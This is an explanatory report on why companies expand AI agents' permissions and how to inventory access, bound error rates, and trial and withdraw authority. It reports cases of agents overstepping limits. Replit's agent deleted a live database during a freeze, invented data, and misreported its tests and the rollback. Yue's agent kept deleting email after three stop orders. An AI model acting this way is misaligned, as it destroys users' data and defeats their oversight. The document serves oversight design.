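*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* discusses a 2007 argument by McAfee and colleagues that, when a project's total cost is unknown, the unrecoverable money already spent on it can indicate how much remains to be done. Someone who knows their key is in one of ten drawers and has searched nine has a good reason to open the last. Past spending gives an investor no information only when the chance that the next dollar will finish the job stays the same however much they have already spent, as it does for someone buying lottery tickets one after another.

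The essay adds that switching also has drawbacks. A person who drops each project as soon as a better one appears may never finish anything, or learn what any of them was worth. This applies fairly directly to agents. If the retailer replaced its agent, staff would have to write new instructions, find new mistakes and check drafts again as they did in January. The months of work are a sunk cost, but the improvements they produced still have value, so a manager who counts those improvements is not escalating.

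The improved instructions and the cost of switching are good reasons to keep the agent, but they give little reason to raise its limit, because the retailer keeps the instructions and avoids the cost whether the limit is $50 or $500. A sponsor may be right that the firm has come too far to start again, but that has no bearing on whether the agent should be able to pay out ten times as much per customer.

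### Other explanations for the same growth

Several other explanations could produce the same rise in access without any commitment to a past decision. They differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Escalation of commitment | People who chose the agent widen its access more than newcomers would, especially after failures |
| Trust earned by results | Access widens after good results and narrows after bad ones, whoever decides |
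| Habituation | People approve more as similar requests pile up, whatever they have invested |
| Normalization of deviance | People come to accept failures that did no harm, and newcomers learn to accept them too |
| Product defaults | Access jumps when a vendor changes a setting, even for people who have just signed up |
| Competitive pressure | Access widens when rivals automate or deadlines tighten, even at firms with little invested |

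Earned trust fits the retailer's case best. Each change followed a period of apparently good work, and the sponsor based the request on an audit. Even sincere trust can lead to a bad decision if the evidence for it doesn't cover the new authority. If earned trust is the right explanation, the retailer will cut the limit should the next audit go badly. If it doesn't, escalation becomes a much better explanation.

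Habituation explains why a person stops reading refund requests in May, but it doesn't easily explain why the sponsor wrote a proposal in September and sent it to someone. Habituation also doesn't require a person to have chosen the agent. Many of the GitHub reviewers Yu and colleagues followed presumably had no part in choosing the agents whose code they reviewed, yet on average they approved more of that code over time.

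The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA's engineers and managers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk as the shuttle kept returning safely. Something similar could happen at the retailer if the agent sometimes refunded the wrong customer, nobody complained, and staff stopped recording such cases as errors. As in escalation, people carry on despite warning signs, but here they do so because they no longer see them as warnings, which can happen even if nobody is defending an earlier choice. Handing the decision to a new manager would therefore help less than it would against escalation, since colleagues would soon teach that manager what counts as normal.

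For coding agents, the clearest evidence points to product defaults. Auto mode is now Claude Code's usual default, so a person in their first hour with the agent may be giving it more freedom than a careful user did a year ago. That person has no investment to protect and has seen no results, good or bad, so neither escalation nor earned trust on the user's part can explain the access. Anthropic's confidence in its own product may explain it.

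Competition could matter just as much to firms. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the most convincing examples of sunk-cost behavior come from organizations and are probably the result of causes such as competition. If other shops start paying refunds of $300 within seconds, the retailer has a reason to raise its limit even if it installed the agent last week. This explanation is hard to test from inside one firm, because competitors' moves and the agent's good results often occur in the same months.

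On the whole, earned trust and defaults explain more of the widening than escalation does, because most of the growth in agents' authority has happened without failures. Escalation is still a plausible reason why people don't reduce an agent's authority, especially where a sponsor's reputation depends on the agent.

### Jason Lemkin and Replit's agent

One public case comes much closer to the classic pattern. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, began building a commercial app with Replit's AI coding agent and posted about it as he went. Three and a half days in, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan. He thought he might end up spending $8,000 a month, and wrote that he wasn't even mad about it.

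By Lemkin's account, the agent had hidden bugs by inventing data and given him false reports about its tests before it did the worst damage. He told it to make no more changes without his permission. During this freeze, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but the rollback worked. Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, yet within days he was using the agent and complaining that it had ignored another freeze.

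Lemkin had put money and long hours into a product he had chosen himself in front of a large audience, and he carried on after receiving very bad news. A student in Arkes and Blumer's experiment who read this as a scenario, with nothing yet spent, might well have declined to start.

Lemkin kept using and paying for the agent after its failures, but there is little sign that he gave it wider access. The agent could change the live database because Replit had not separated that database from the copy used for development. The freeze was an instruction that the software didn't enforce. A product default therefore explains the dangerous access better than escalation does, though escalation may explain why he kept using the agent.

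Lemkin had sensible reasons even for staying with Replit. He had his data back and a partly working app that he would have to rebuild if he left. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company was separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Lemkin was also testing in public what such tools could do, so even a failure gave him something to write about. Showing that his past spending kept him there would require comparing him with someone who knew the same facts but had spent nothing.

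### Questions that separate escalation from earned trust

People inside a firm can make that comparison, at least roughly. Someone judging whether an agent's access has grown for good reasons could ask these questions.

- **Had anything gone wrong before the access grew?** Without bad news, the growth isn't escalation, although it may still be a mistake. If there was bad news, it matters whether the request mentioned it.
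- **Would someone who took over today grant the same access?** Give a colleague who had no part in choosing the agent its record and the proposed limit, and leave out what the firm has spent. If the colleague would grant much less, the sponsor's commitment may be making up the difference, though the sponsor may also know things that the record leaves out.
- **Does the argument rest on what the agent has done or on what the firm has put in?** "It made no errors in 1,500 refunds" is evidence about the agent. "We've spent nine months on this" is at most a reason to keep it.
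- **Has the definition of an acceptable error changed since the start?** If staff now overlook failures that they would have reported in January, normalization of deviance is a more likely explanation than either escalation or trust.
- **Did anyone decide on the access at all?** If it came with an update or with the product's original settings, the firm should look at its defaults before it looks at its managers' motives.
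- **What result would make the sponsor ask for a lower limit?** A sponsor whose trust depends on results should be able to name one. If every result so far has become an argument for more access, including the bad ones, that is close to what Staw described.

The retailer's sponsor would do fairly well on most of these. Nothing has visibly gone wrong, and the sponsor cites results rather than effort in the request. But the audit covered only refunds of up to $50, and a colleague with no stake in the agent would probably want to know how it handles $400 claims before letting it pay them.

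## Listing the access that agents have accumulated

If an agent's access grew mostly through good results and default settings, probably no one decided how much it should have in total, and its permissions may be spread across several systems. Before anyone at the invented retailer can judge the request for a $500 limit, someone has to find out what the agent can already do. Okta, which sells software for managing accounts and logins, reduces the task to three questions in *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026): where the agents are, what they can connect to, and what they can do.

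### What firms say they know

Security vendors paid for most of the 2026 surveys on this subject, and alarming results help them sell their products. One vendor, Illumio, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents let AI make decisions or take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. The figure doesn't measure how much authority each firm gave up, since a firm that had dropped approval for one trivial task could presumably answer yes.

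In the same survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Other surveys show a similar gap between general confidence and specific knowledge. Of the 202 IT and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates questioned for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents, 94% were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% had made sure of it. When the data security company Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 leaders, 23% reported full visibility of the agents they run, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. Depending on the definition used, the share of firms that know what their agents are doing could therefore be between 23% and 84%.

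The most independent of these surveys is by ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in auditing, security and related jobs, although it sells courses in AI auditing. It polled more than 3,400 people in these fields. Only 36% said that people approve most AI actions beforehand, and 20% didn't know how their organization oversees AI decisions. More than half (56%) didn't know how quickly they could stop an AI system in a security incident, though some of them may have colleagues who do.

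Some firms may also be getting more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the news outlet VentureBeat of firms that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Few firms are likely to have changed their plans in a month, so some of the drop probably comes from differences in who answered.

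### Finding the agents and naming their owners

Most firms can't get a full list of agents from one place. In a survey that the security company Zenity commissioned for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 43% of organizations used four or more agent platforms and only 5% used one. Fifty-four percent reported having between 1 and 100 agents that nobody had officially approved.

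A firm can start with the list of agents on each platform it pays for. It can then check which API keys its payment, email and database services have issued, which AI subscriptions staff have claimed as expenses, and which code repositories contain configuration files for agents. A key that nobody can match to a person or a known program may belong to an unlisted agent.

The search should include agents that have stopped running, because they often keep their credentials. Arrakis Security analyzed thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks and found that about 76% of those still switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*). The 180-day figure is a better estimate of how many agents firms have abandoned, since some agents run only once a quarter. Arrakis sells agent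 security, and its customers may not be typical.

Arrakis also found that someone outside the organization could trigger about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that doesn't check who is sending the request. The agent would then run with all the access it had when people last used it. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says nobody removes this access because in most companies nobody owns the agent.

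The next step is therefore to name one person for each agent who can say what it is for and whether it still needs its access. Only 15% of the organizations in the Zenity survey said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer was that between 26% and 50% of them did. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio argues that the business leader who approved the agent should answer for what it does, while the head of security should control what it can reach and how quickly the firm can stop it. Without a named owner, he says, security ends up responsible for business decisions by default.

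At the retailer, the sponsor is the obvious owner, but whoever runs the payment system should confirm what the agent's payment key allows, because the sponsor may know only what the agent is supposed to do.

### Reading the configuration files

Coding agents keep many of their permissions in files, so those permissions are relatively easy to list. Researchers have counted these permissions in public code repositories, and the results show how much a file can leave out.

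In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) searched 32,564 established open-source projects for files belonging to five coding tools, and found them in 2,853. About 91% of those projects had a file of written instructions for the agent. Settings files, which can hold permissions, were much rarer, appearing in fewer than 20% of the projects that used Claude Code or Cursor. The search couldn't find GitHub Copilot's settings because they are on GitHub's website, not in the repository. A file doesn't prove that anyone uses the agent, although 72% of the projects also contained code changes credited to one.

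A written instruction is easy to mistake for an enforced limit. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) identified 870 security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of these rules, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match, had a built-in control that could enforce them in full. For example, a user can block the command named in "do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because none of them scans the content of a change for secrets. Yan checked only whether a suitable control existed, not whether anyone had turned it on, and some teams may enforce their rules with other software. A list of access should still record such a rule as an instruction unless someone can identify the control that enforces it.

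Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files from a sample of 10,008 repositories and found permission limits in only 31 of them (0.5%). By comparison, 33% of the files that define automated workflows on GitHub declared their permissions. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many of the agent files were written instructions, which wouldn't be expected to contain permissions, and Madatha describes the search program as fragile. He also proposes his own software as the remedy. Of the agent files, 58% had never changed since they were added, but half were no more than about four months old.

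Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, looked for risky settings in 2,660 public repositories that combined at least two kinds of agent component. They report a problem in 15.4%, a figure that combines two kinds of setting. In 6.2% of the repositories, a file approved a broad class of actions in advance, such as running any Python program. In 9.8%, a file told the agent to fetch a tool from the internet without specifying a version. Only the first is a grant of access, but if the version is unspecified, the program behind a grant can change without anyone editing the list, so the list should record versions too.

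These files are easy to misread. The researchers had counted rules that approved the file-search command "find" as permission to run anything, because "find" can launch other programs. But Claude Code still asks before it uses "find" that way, so they withdrew 62 findings. Similarly, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings file turns on auto mode, Claude Code ignores that line. Someone who lists permissions from the file alone would overestimate what the agent can do without asking.

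Files in a shared repository can also understate access. Kapner and colleagues found broad permission to run commands in the settings of only 2.5% of the repositories, whereas Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's command-line users had saved a rule approving at least one shell command. Anthropic's figure includes narrow rules, which explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that developers keep their personal rules in files they don't share. A firm that scans only its repositories would miss those rules, so it would also have to check each developer's machine.

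Add-ons can give an agent additional access. Developers can install skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that teach an agent a task. *SkillScope* (2026) tested 68,312 published skills and confirmed that 6,590 (about 10%) took actions that their task didn't require.

### Tracing what each credential reaches

A configuration file may name a credential without showing what that credential can do. To find out, someone has to look it up in the service that issued it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates several levels at which a firm can limit access, and each one suggests something to write down:

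- which tools the agent can see
- what it can do with each tool, including the largest amount and the permitted recipients
- how much data comes back to the agent
- what it can pass on to other agents.

The last item, access through other agents, is easy to miss. Arrakis found agents that could hand a task to a second agent with separate credentials, so the first agent received the results of access that nobody gave it. If the retailer's support agent can ask a finance agent for a customer's history, the support agent's list should include whatever the finance agent would send back.

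The trace should also cover what happens after a service receives a request, such as the automatic database update in Karp's example. The people who run each service are most likely to know about such effects, so they should check the relevant entries.

### Comparing access held with access used

Comparing the list with the service's logs can show the difference between what an agent can do and what it has done. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by counting, at each step of a task, the permissions that the agent could use but doesn't need for that step, and then adding up the counts.

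Suppose an agent has to read a file, change a setting and send a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unnecessary ones at each step, for a total of six. If it gets each permission when needed but keeps it afterwards, it has zero unnecessary permissions at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three. If each permission ends with its step, the total is zero.

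The researchers also ran 12 simulated workflows. Agents with full access finished with an average of 22.3 permissions, of which 16.8 had never been necessary and 5.5 had been necessary earlier in the task. A firm that looks only for access its agents have never used would miss the second group, so the list should also include the date each permission was last used. The researchers knew exactly what each step required because they had designed the workflows, but a firm has to guess, and a permission that looks unused in September may be essential for a job that runs every December.

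An agent's use of a permission doesn't prove that it needs it either, since agents in tests often chose a tool with more privilege than the task required. And many firms would struggle to make the comparison at all. In the Cequence survey, 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*.

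Finally, the list should record who granted each piece of access, when and why. People are reluctant to remove access if they don't know what might break, so access with no recorded reason tends to stay. If nobody remembers the reason, "unknown" is a more useful entry than a plausible guess.

The retailer's list might look like this in September:

| Credential | What it allows | Who granted it, when and why | Last used | Access never used |
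|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support inbox account | Read messages, draft replies, send replies | Support manager, January, to draft replies | Today | Sending replies |
| Payment key | Refund up to $50 per customer request, read records of payments to the retailer's bank | Finance manager, March, for small refunds; no record of who ended approvals in June | Today | Reading bank payment records |
| Order system account | Read, change and cancel any order | Unknown | Today | Unknown, because warehouse staff use the same account |
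| Mailing list key | Export every subscriber's address | A contractor who has left, January, for a test | January | Nothing; the test used it once |

The sponsor's request describes an agent that drafts replies and pays small refunds, but the list shows that it can also write to customers without staff seeing the message, cancel orders and export the mailing list. The clean audit of 1,500 refunds did not cover these other actions.

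The agent's access to bank payment records probably came with the payment key, which someone made by copying the accounting software's key. The retailer could remove that access today, along with the ability to send replies and the whole mailing list key, without affecting the agent's work. The mailing list key wouldn't stand out in the last column because the agent used it once, but the date shows that nobody has needed it for eight months. A regular access review could catch unused access like this.

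### Signs that the list is incomplete

The order system account shows why shared accounts are a warning sign. The log may show that 40 orders were cancelled in August, but not whether the agent or the warehouse staff cancelled them. The problem seems common. In a survey announced in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, also describes agents that rely on shared credentials with broad permissions.

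When access has no recorded owner or reason, often nobody decided to grant it. An agent may have connected to a system without security approval. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 26% of respondents to Illumio's survey said this had happened. A team may also have copied a configuration file, including permissions that someone elsewhere chose for a different project. About 10% of the configuration files in Madatha's sample were exact copies of files in other repositories, though many files in the sample had nothing to do with agents.

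A firm can also test the list against the logs of its important services. It samples recent actions, such as 50 refunds, 50 changes to orders and 50 exports of customer data, and traces each one to the person or agent that took it and the grant that allowed it. Any action it can't trace suggests that the list is missing an entry.

The retailer would fail this test on the order system. It could give the agent a separate account that can only read orders, then check the logs again after a month. If the agent's work continues as before, the agent didn't need to change or cancel orders. If something breaks, the retailer will learn what that access was for.

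## Deciding whether good results justify wider access

The retailer now has a list of what its agent can do, and the sponsor wants to let the agent refund ten times as much per customer. The evidence for the request is an audit of 1,500 refunds that found no errors. That result puts an upper limit on how often the agent could be making mistakes, but only for the kind of refund the auditors checked.

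### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gets a fraction p of its refunds wrong, and its errors are independent. The chance that n refunds are all correct is then (1 − p)^n. If the agent got 1% wrong, the chance of 1,500 correct refunds would be about 3 in 10 million, so the audit all but rules out that rate. If it got 0.1% wrong, the chance would be 22%, so a clean audit would not be surprising.

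By convention, statisticians rule out error rates that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used it to warn surgeons about keyhole operations. In the published series they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died because of an injury to a major blood vessel, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest.

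For 1,500 refunds the bound is 0.2%, or six bad refunds a month among 3,000. If each was for the full amount allowed, they would cost $300 a month at the $50 limit and $3,000 at the $500 limit. Shorter records allow much larger losses:

| Refunds checked, all correct | Highest error rate not ruled out | Bad refunds a month | Monthly cost at $50 | Monthly cost at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 777 | $39,000 | $390,000 |
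| 50 | 5.8% | 175 | $8,700 | $87,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 15 | $750 | $7,500 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 6 | $300 | $3,000 |

Six bad refunds a month is a pessimistic figure, and the most likely number is lower. A retailer that considered every error rate equally likely before seeing the record would now expect about two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends combining the record with other knowledge about the risk. In its example, none of 167 patients has a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists use in scans, so the rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%. But the old contrast agent causes such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If the new one probably resembles it, the best estimate of the risk is 0.022%, and the upper bound falls to 0.11%.

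### Errors that the audit could miss

The bound covers only errors that the auditors would have noticed. If they catch half, the bound doubles to 0.4%, or 12 bad refunds a month, which would cost up to $6,000 at the higher limit. Even half may be optimistic, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most of the hidden defects in place. The retailer could measure how many errors its own auditors catch by slipping in refunds it knows are wrong.

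*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study's researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients before accepting that the treatment caused no harm. An audit of refunds can also happen too early. If a customer gets a refund on Monday and sends back an empty box three weeks later, an audit the day after the refund would count it as correct.

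Errors can also come in clusters. If the agent misreads a new returns policy, it may get every claim under that policy wrong, and an audit of earlier refunds would find none of these errors. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes software for controlling agents, point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) that similar cases therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

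They also warn about records from periods when a person approved each action. If the reviewer stopped the bad actions, the reviewer deserves part of the credit for the clean record. The sponsor's audit avoids this problem if all 1,500 refunds date from after June, when staff stopped approving them. A mix of spring and summer refunds would be weaker evidence.

### When the record no longer applies

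No refund in the audit was above $50, so the $3,000 figure is based on the assumption that the agent handles a $400 claim as well as a $40 one. Some of the work is the same, such as finding the order and reading the customer's message. But larger claims may involve photographs of damage, serial numbers and people who return a different item from the one they bought. The agent has also never deleted customer records, and its results on small refunds are not evidence of how well it would do that.

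Research on self-driving cars suggests that evidence from an old setting can add fairly little in a new one. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car has completed 200 driving scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises a cautious estimate of confidence in the car's safety only from 84% to 90%, and further scenarios from the old setting would add little. The new setting in that example was also less hazardous than the old one, whereas $500 refunds are probably harder to judge than $50 ones.

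The agent may change too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists many possible causes, including updates to its model, instructions, tools or memory. A newer model may handle difficult claims better on average but make new mistakes on easy ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable, so reliability needs its own tests. The safest course is to count only refunds made since the last significant change. Even if the agent stays the same, its record can become less relevant when its work changes, for instance if the retailer starts selling phones as well as socks.

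The arithmetic is least useful when someone is trying to cause an error. A thief who finds a message that gets a refund will send it again, so last month's error rate is a poor guide to next month's. A higher limit also gives thieves more reason to look for such a message. Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that a researcher at OpenAI says he lost $450,000 when an agent he had given its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet sent all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money.

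### Summer Yue's two inboxes

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described moving an AI agent to her real inbox after it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She asked the agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw that ran on her own computer, to check the real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

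Yue's agent started deleting her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts, which include a screenshot of her messages to the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and by 6:03 she had told it three times to stop. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but Yue's screenshots suggest that it deleted less. The agent planned to trash everything from before February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep, and later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

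Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue working, and that her instruction to wait was lost as a result. She was not sure this was the only cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

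If compaction was the cause, more weeks of the same testing would not have exposed the failure, because the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. A thousand clean sessions would have shown that the agent's error rate was low with small inboxes, but would have given no information about large ones.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. She trusted the agent because it had done well on an easier task. There had been no bad results beforehand, so this was not escalation of commitment. Like Jason Lemkin's freeze, her instruction to wait had nothing to enforce it. If she had let the agent read her email but not delete it, her messages would have been safe even when it forgot the instruction.

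### Schemes that let agents earn access

Some designers want to tie access explicitly to results. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes its system for doing this in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. An agent gains and loses permissions according to a score from 0 to 100, which covers its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, and the rest comes from safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency.

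A new agent can only read and list information, however well it did in tests. It must keep its score at 96 or more throughout a window of 50 actions to reach the top level, where it has full access and people check its actions only afterwards. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls too low.

Fifty actions are too few for the retailer. Even if all 50 were correct, the agent could still be getting 5.8% of refunds wrong. At 3,000 refunds a month, it would finish the 50 in half a day. The agent can also be promoted without getting all 50 right. If accuracy is the percentage of tasks done correctly, it could get 8 wrong and still score 96, provided it was perfect on the other four measures.

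The scheme also covers problems that the rule of three leaves out. It mixes test cases with known answers into the agent's real work, which can expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. It retests the agent whenever someone changes its instructions, configuration or tools, and blocks any new version that makes even one unauthorized tool call in a simulated attack. AWS offers its score ranges and weights as a starting template. The retailer could keep these tests but require about two weeks of refunds instead of half a day.

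Taneja and Weber start from the error rate that a firm is willing to accept and work out how many correct actions in a row the agent needs. It needs 59 for a limit of 5%, 149 for 2%, and 598 for 0.5%. They criticize the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, but acknowledge that ten is still the default in their own software. They would always require supervision for some actions, such as deleting a code repository, because these can't be undone, however good the agent's record is.

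Their method can create a lot of work for approvers. Each rejection resets the count to zero, so they estimate that an agent would need 965 approvals on average to get 149 in a row. But that estimate assumes the agent fails exactly 2% of the time, the most the firm would tolerate. An agent that almost never fails would need only slightly more than 149. The method also lets some bad permissions through. If a firm tested 100 permissions and the agent's error rate was at the limit for every one, about five would pass by luck.

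An earlier design, in *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), also requires a person to authorize each promotion. An agent can be promoted only if people are correcting it less often than they were three review periods earlier. Taken literally, this rule would hold back an agent that had made no errors from the start, since its correction rate could not fall. Weber and Taneja recognize that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and they recommend planting errors to find out.

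Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose certificates based on tests instead of a track record. An outside body would examine an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, from helping a user who directs the work to acting with no user involvement. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions and tools in one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

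That rule would stop a firm from relying on an old record after an update, but somebody has to recognize that the environment has changed. Yue might not have thought of a bigger inbox as a new environment. A certificate would also show only that the agent consulted people as much as its level required, not that it was safe. If the outside body wanted to limit the error rate too, the same calculation would apply as for the retailer. Even a perfect score on 369 tasks, the size of one well-known test of computer use, would be consistent with error rates of up to 0.8%.

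### Trying the higher limit without risking much

Refusing the sponsor's request also has drawbacks. Staff must decide every claim above $50, customers wait longer, and staff who see too many routine requests get used to them and pay less attention. When Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 add-ons, their software stopped it 170 times. Letting ordinary commands through would have removed 145 of those stops and kept the 25 for more dangerous actions, such as running code straight from the internet. Breeanna Whitehead, who runs an AI consultancy, told Goldman that people who check everything an agent produces end up wondering why AI feels like more work.

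The retailer should also compare the agent's error rate with that of its staff. If staff get 1% of larger claims wrong, an agent that gets 0.5% wrong would be an improvement, as long as its mistakes are no more expensive. One visible mistake could easily distort that comparison. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people were significantly less willing to give an agent permissions after it had made a mistake. Caution is reasonable after a mistake, but one wrong refund in the audit of 1,500 would have raised the upper bound on the error rate only from 0.2% to about 0.3%.

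The retailer can plan a trial by starting with the loss it is prepared to accept. Suppose staff handle 400 claims a month for between $50 and $500, and the retailer could tolerate losing $1,000 a month on them. Two bad refunds of $500 would reach that limit, which is an error rate of 0.5%, so the agent needs 598 correct decisions on claims of this size.

The agent can make those decisions without paying anyone. The retailer could give it 598 claims that staff have already settled, hide the staff's decisions, and have someone look into every disagreement. The sample should include the largest claims and the longest, most confusing conversations, since those are most likely to reveal a problem like Yue's. If the agent makes one mistake, the retailer needs about 950 cases instead of 598 to support the same limit. The retailer should choose the size of the trial and the number of mistakes it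 will allow before starting, because continuing until the results look good would make the limit too optimistic.

Past claims can't show how customers will behave once they realize that an agent is issuing the refunds. The next step is therefore a live trial that limits both each refund and the total, for example to $150 per refund and $5,000 a month for all refunds above $50. Refunds above $50 could then cost at most $5,000 in the first month, even if every one was wrong or a thief worked out how to persuade the agent to pay. Unlike an estimate from the rule of three, that cap holds even if errors are related, auditors miss mistakes or customers are dishonest.

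*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes similar reasoning for new aircraft. Test flights can't show that a type of aircraft will operate without failure for its whole service life. They can provide enough confidence to fly a small fleet for, say, the first six months, and safe flights in that period then support another six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the same approach for self-driving cars and calls it "confidence bootstrapping". The retailer could likewise go from $150 to $300 and then to $500, each time using results from claims of the new size.

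If the sponsor later wants the agent to delete customer records, the retailer could first let it work on a copy of the database, because even one wrong deletion in a small live trial could be permanent. The retailer could then make live deletions reversible for 30 days, which would give staff time to find and restore wrongly deleted records.

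## Setting the conditions for withdrawal before access is granted

The trial caps the retailer's monthly losses, but someone must still decide whether a run of bad refunds should end the trial. That decision is easiest to make in September, when there is no bad news and the sponsor has nothing to defend. After several expensive mistakes, escalation of commitment becomes much more likely. A withdrawal condition lets the retailer decide before then. Experiments on failing projects suggest that such conditions can help, though their effect depends heavily on who writes them and how easily someone can waive them.

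### Experiments on abandoning a failing project

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several techniques for getting people to stop backing a losing investment. Participants made a first investment, learned that it had gone badly, and decided how much more to put in. Setting a minimum target beforehand, on the understanding that missing it would mean a change of course, helped. Making failure less threatening and judging people on how they reached their decision also helped. Judging them on how the decision turned out tended to make them invest more.

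The retailer could use all three techniques by writing down an error limit, promising that a failed trial won't count against the sponsor, and evaluating the sponsor on how they weighed the evidence rather than on how much money the agent saved.

The result on accountability has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and marks it as failed. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, then tried again with more people and a stronger form of accountability, and found no effect either time. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that judging people on their decision process works by making them look for information more even-handedly, which takes time. A short experiment might therefore miss the benefit, which is a reason to keep testing the technique but not yet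 to rely on it.

FORRT lists no attempt to replicate the results on minimum targets or on making failure less threatening. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested a related idea in a working organization and found that lowering the risk that a project would fail did not reduce escalation.

Research on product launches suggests that a stopping rule's effect may depend on who sets it. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), senior executives chose whether to continue or stop a launch that had failed, and they leaned strongly towards continuing. Neither better information about the product nor having the executives write their own stopping rule at launch did much to change this. A rule set by someone else worked better, and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better still, but no technique removed the bias completely.

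*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that some of the participants ignored the rule they had written. The paper's own experiment, with about 130 participants, suggests how a person can abandon a rule without feeling that they have done so. Participants assessed a new product and later received figures showing that the company would do better to drop it. Those who had started with a high opinion of the product read the new figures on market share and growth more favorably than they should have. Participants also came to give more weight to a factor when the news about it seemed good and less when it seemed bad.

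The retailer's sponsor could do the same after a bad month. If the condition is only that the agent must "perform well", the sponsor can point out that customers are getting their money faster than ever. The sponsor may even sincerely believe that speed was always the main purpose. Specifying one measure, one number and one period in the condition makes this much harder. Biyalogorsky and colleagues likewise recommend stopping rules based on objective data.

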